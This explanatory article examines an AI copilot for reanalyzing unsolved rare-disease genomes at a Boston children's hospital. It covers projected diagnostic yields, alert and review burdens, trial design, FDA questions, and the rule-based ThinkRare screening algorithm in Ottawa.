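The grant is charitable money, but the Foundation has an interest in the tool's success. Its wealth depends on the value of the company, and a tool that diagnoses sick children would be good publicity for both. This doesn't make the tool less useful to patients, but it is a reason to have someone else evaluate it.

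The Foundation describes the copilot as "platform-agnostic," which presumably means it will work with any company's model. If so, a hospital could switch to a competitor's model that was better or cheaper. The center could also run the same cases through several models and publish the results, which would be more informative than another study of one company's product.

### What the copilot is supposed to do

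The Foundation describes a low-cost tool that helps clinical teams reanalyze rare disease cases more quickly and consistently. Brownstein wants clinicians outside large specialist hospitals to be able to upload a patient's data securely and have every variant evaluated properly.

She said the aim was to make the tool "accessible to everyone," but the users she described were clinicians and researchers who already know how to analyze a genome and don't have time to start again after a negative test. The tool would save them time. A small hospital with nobody who can judge a variant would still have to find someone.

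The hospital already has a tool with a similar name, the "co-pilot geneticist", which OpenAI credited with more than 40 diagnoses. The Foundation says the center is still building the genetics copilot. The two may be internal and public versions of the same project, but nobody has confirmed this. The 40 diagnoses don't show how well the genetics copilot would work for users outside the hospital.

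Brownstein mainly hopes that rerunning old cases will become cheap, because a hospital that could do it often should find more diagnoses. Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI co-author, said on the same panel that the next step is for the model to check whether each new paper is relevant to an old case and, if confident, email a researcher. Alan Beggs, the center's director, similarly expects AI agents to review the files in the background.

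This would remove a real obstacle, since at present someone usually has to remember an old case and ask for a reanalysis.

But alerts are only useful if most of them are worth reading. The Australian program Talos found only about 20 diagnoses in more than two years of monthly reruns on 4,735 people. At that rate, rerunning 2,000 files would lead to about eight diagnoses over the same period. If a copilot reran those files every month and sent a false alert for just 1% of them, reviewers would also get 20 false alerts a month, or more than 500 in total.

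Talos avoids much of this work by reporting only variants whose evidence has changed. A language model would need a similar rule, or it might propose a new set of weak candidates on every run. The confidence threshold would also be hard to set, because the model's scores in the Boston study were not reliable probabilities.

The center will also have to decide what to do when a company replaces its model. One option is to test each new model on the solved cases the team used in 2025 before using it on unsolved ones. This would show if a new model was worse at the task, but it would be a weaker test of improvement because some of those diagnoses may since have appeared in papers that the model can find by searching.

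### How many more diagnoses could the center make?

Beggs expects AI to point quickly to the answer for "a good number" of the center's roughly 2,000 undiagnosed families.

At the study's yield of 4.8%, about 96 of 2,000 families would receive a diagnosis, with a range of 58 to 150 based on the study's confidence interval. These estimates assume that the remaining families resemble the cases in the study, which may not be true.

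If the remaining files include few sudden deaths, the yield could be closer to the 9.1% seen in the study's other three groups, which would mean about 180 diagnoses. However, leaving out the seven rediscoveries lowers the estimate from 96 to just under 60.

The 2,000 families probably also include most of the 358 cases that the team has already analyzed without success. Leaving out all 358 reduces the estimate from 96 to about 79. A newer model might solve some of those cases, but this would be a second attempt at the hardest ones, so the study's yield can't be used to predict how many.

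The model could process 2,000 cases in 200 to 330 hours of computer time, and many cases can run at once. Human review would take much longer. If each case had two to six candidates and two people each spent 15 minutes on every candidate (an illustrative figure), review would take 2,000 to 6,000 hours, or roughly one to three years of full-time work for one person.

Families that aren't enrolled can contact the center directly by phone or email, even if their doctor won't refer them. Brownstein values this because, in her experience with her own relatives, medical teams can keep patients out of research. Families still need to have heard of the center, and it may not find anything.

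Families who refer themselves add to the same queue. If publicity about the 18 diagnoses brings in many new families, the center will need more reviewers even before it opens the tool to other hospitals.

### Following up *S1PR1* and vitiligo

One of the study's leads, a possible link between the gene *S1PR1* and vitiligo, could matter to people without a rare disease. Brownstein thought the patient's file was number 151 in a series that now has about 3,100.

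The patient's heart defect is transposition of the great vessels, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched. Brownstein's team had examined the case several times without finding an answer.

According to OpenAI, the patient's shortened version of the *S1PR1* receptor might send signals that reduce pigment production, and it might also help immune cells stay in the skin. That would fit what doctors know about vitiligo, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make pigment.

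The scientist helping the team works in the building next door and, according to Brownstein, first cloned the gene in 1988. By late August, the team was researching whether the variant causes the disease, according to Spichak. Brownstein hopes the work could eventually lead to a new treatment.

Vitiligo affects very roughly one person in 100, so a patient could easily have both vitiligo and an unrelated rare variant by chance. A plausible mechanism doesn't rule this out, because a model that can search thousands of papers will find one for many genes.

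Laboratory experiments could show whether the shortened receptor behaves as the model predicted. Researchers could also test the link by looking for other people with both damaging *S1PR1* variants and vitiligo, and by checking whether any of the patient's relatives have the variant without the disease. Even if the evidence supports the link, it may explain only a few cases of vitiligo. Developing a treatment would be a separate project and take much longer.

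Besides *HSPB8*, a second gene from the neuromuscular group, *CDK13*, may cause a wider range of illness than doctors have recognized, according to OpenAI. Other hospitals could help follow up on this lead by looking for similar patients in their own records, even if they never used the copilot.

### What a larger trial should measure

OpenAI calls for prospective studies at several hospitals to compare language-model reanalysis with standard practice. In a prospective study, researchers choose what to measure before they follow the cases. They could therefore record things that nobody recorded in 2025, and OpenAI lists six of these.

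| Measure | What it would tell a hospital |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield | How many more patients get a confirmed diagnosis |
| Time to a candidate | How much sooner specialists have a plausible variant to investigate |
| Clinician effort | How many hours specialists spend on each case |
| False-positive burden | How much work goes into candidates that turn out to be wrong |
| Cost | Whether the extra diagnoses are affordable |
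| Effects on care | Whether a diagnosis changes treatment or monitoring |

The choice of comparison matters as much as the measures. Many hospitals normally reanalyze a case only when someone asks, and almost any method would find more diagnoses than that. A trial that compared the copilot only with this standard practice could succeed even if a free program such as Talos would have done just as well. A third group, whose cases went through a conventional program, would solve this problem.

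The trial would also have to be large. If the copilot diagnosed 5% of cases and the alternative diagnosed 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two groups would take nearly all of the Manton Center's 2,000 undiagnosed families, and three would need more than the center has. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to involve several hospitals, besides needing to find out whether the method works outside Boston.

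Running both methods on the same cases would probably require fewer patients, because each case would serve as its own comparison. This design would work well for comparing yields but poorly for measuring effects on care, since a doctor who received both sets of results could not treat the same patient twice, once with each set.

Effects on care would be the hardest to measure. In the large British and Irish study of children with developmental disorders, a diagnosis changed the medical management of 28% of patients. If the same were true here, 900 cases with a 5% yield would produce 45 diagnoses and a change in care for about 13 people. Researchers could describe what happened to those 13 but would learn little about whether the changes improved their health.

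"Time to a candidate" is a useful measure for the specialists, but families would care more about the time to a result. Review, laboratory confirmation and counseling all come after the candidate. In a trial, the time to a candidate could fall substantially while the time to a result barely changes, so the trial should record the dates of both.

OpenAI also recommends that researchers record the exact version of each prompt, check that the papers the model cites support its claims, and log the model's output and what people did with it. It also recommends calibrating the model's confidence scores so that reviewers can read them as probabilities, which they could not do in the Boston study.

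If a trial takes several years, the model will also probably be out of date before it ends. The researchers could keep the same model throughout and get a clear result about an old product, or they could allow upgrades on dates fixed in advance and report each period separately. The second option is messier but closer to how a hospital would use the tool. OpenAI notes that newer general models and GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences system, will need their own evaluations.

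RAPID, a US government program on AI and rare disease, may make such comparisons easier. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is funding it with up to $98.5 million over four and a half years. A team led by the University of North Carolina will assemble a large dataset that links medical records with genetic data and reports from patients. Another team, led by the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks, will build a platform for testing AI tools against common standards. RAPID will also hold competitions open to outside researchers.

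OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google have pledged in-kind support, such as computing credits. ARPA-H does not name the Manton Center among the organizations, but a shared test could show how a copilot compares with its competitors. Tests on stored data can't measure how much time doctors spend or whether patients benefit, so they would not replace a trial in hospitals.

### What would another hospital need?

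The first requirement is genetic data. Beggs said sequencing a genome now costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan, yet insurers have been slow to pay for it. He thinks people should have their genomes sequenced if any part of their condition is undiagnosed or uncertain. Even if the first analysis finds nothing, the data can be analyzed again later.

Beggs's comparison makes sequencing look a little cheaper than it is, because the price of producing the data doesn't include the hours specialists may spend interpreting it. Still, if insurers won't cover the first test, a hospital will have few genomes to reanalyze, and a better copilot won't help patients who have never been sequenced.

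The hospital must then put the data into a form the model can use, which took the Boston team a lot of effort. Shringarpure hopes models will be able to work from raw files. Until they can, the software that prepares the data may be the most valuable part of the copilot for another hospital.

Hospitals would also need enough specialist time to review the candidates. A hospital with 200 unsolved cases similar to Boston's could expect about ten diagnoses, with a plausible range of six to 15. To find them, its specialists would have to review between 400 and 1,200 candidates, which would take 200 to 600 hours at the same pace. A large teaching hospital might find the time, but a smaller one would probably have to share reviewers with other hospitals or send its candidates to a central team.

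The hospital should also arrange laboratory confirmation and genetic counseling before it runs the first case. This is harder with old files, because the patient's original doctor may have left or retired. In those cases, the hospital has to decide who else should receive the automatic alert.

Privacy would also be more complicated than in the study, because the tool would have to protect data uploaded by many hospitals. Each hospital would need to know where its data go, who can see them, and whether the company behind the model keeps them. If the tool is platform-agnostic, hospitals might need this information for every model it offers.

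Another question to settle is whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate the copilot as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. The Boston team asked its model for an explanation that a specialist could check, which should help meet this condition.

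Another condition may be harder to meet, because the exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals from diagnostic tests. A variant table is derived from a sequencing machine's raw signal through several steps, so whether software that analyzes the table is exempt may depend on how the FDA interprets the law. The agency can revise the guidance that explains its interpretation, so a hospital should check the current version before using a copilot in patient care.

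OpenAI does not present the study as support for using its products in diagnosis, so a hospital that made the copilot part of patient care would need evidence, either its own or the center's, that the tool was safe.

Smaller clinics might get help from OCHIN, another recipient in the Foundation's second wave. OCHIN helps community and rural providers adopt digital tools and is starting a national AI program. It already works with the kind of clinic Brownstein wants to reach. The Foundation does not describe any joint work between OCHIN and the Manton Center.

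### ThinkRare looks for children nobody has tested

A reanalysis copilot can only help patients who have already had a genetic test. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, looks for children who have not had one.

ThinkRare applies expert-written rules, rather than a language model, to information that the hospital collects routinely. It covers around 300,000 patient charts, according to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*. When a child's record meets the criteria, the system prompts a clinician to consider a referral and genetic testing. It does not predict which disease the child has.

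The project began as research in 2020–21 and is now part of the hospital's routine work. The team reports flagging about five to ten patients a month. One recent patient received a confirmed diagnosis at five months old.

In August 2026, Spichak reported 21 diagnoses and a success rate of 70%. The University of Ottawa had earlier reported 17 diagnoses and a rate of 71%, compared with about a third of patients referred in the usual way. These percentages imply that only about 30 children had completed testing by August. With so few children, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

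ThinkRare's 70% success rate and the Boston model's 4.8% don't show that ThinkRare works better, because most of the Boston patients were difficult cases that several analyses had already failed to solve. ThinkRare picks out children with strong signs of a genetic disease who have never had the obvious test, so its success rate should be high.

The rate also doesn't measure how many children ThinkRare misses. The University of Ottawa estimates that 1 to 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder. Among 300,000 patients, that would be 3,000 to 9,000, and probably more at a children's hospital. Many of them will already have a diagnosis, but 21 is still very few in comparison. Cautious rules limit false alarms and spare families unnecessary tests, but they overlook children whose records look less striking.

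Ivan Terekhov, who directs research informatics and AI at CHEO's research institute, told Spichak that much of the useful information is in doctors' notes and other free text, which the current rules can't use. The next version will use language models to read those notes and flag more children. That could find some of the missing cases, but the 70% rate might fall as the system includes less obvious ones. A lower rate could still be a success if more children got a diagnosis overall.

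The team is working to bring ThinkRare to other hospitals. Because hospitals use different record systems, the team plans an app or another software connection that can adapt to several of them. The University of Ottawa says wider use would require funding, and Spichak reports that regulators would have to approve a national rollout in Canada.

ThinkRare makes less work for a new hospital in one respect, because it flags only a few children and the rest stay with the usual genetic service. But every flagged child needs an appointment and a test. Alexandre White-Brown, the project's manager, argues that early referral can save work elsewhere, since one specialist may be able to follow a child who would otherwise have seen three or four.

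A hospital could use both approaches. If ThinkRare's diagnosis rate is about 70%, about 30% of the children it sends for testing would remain undiagnosed, and the hospital could reanalyze their stored genetic data a few years later.
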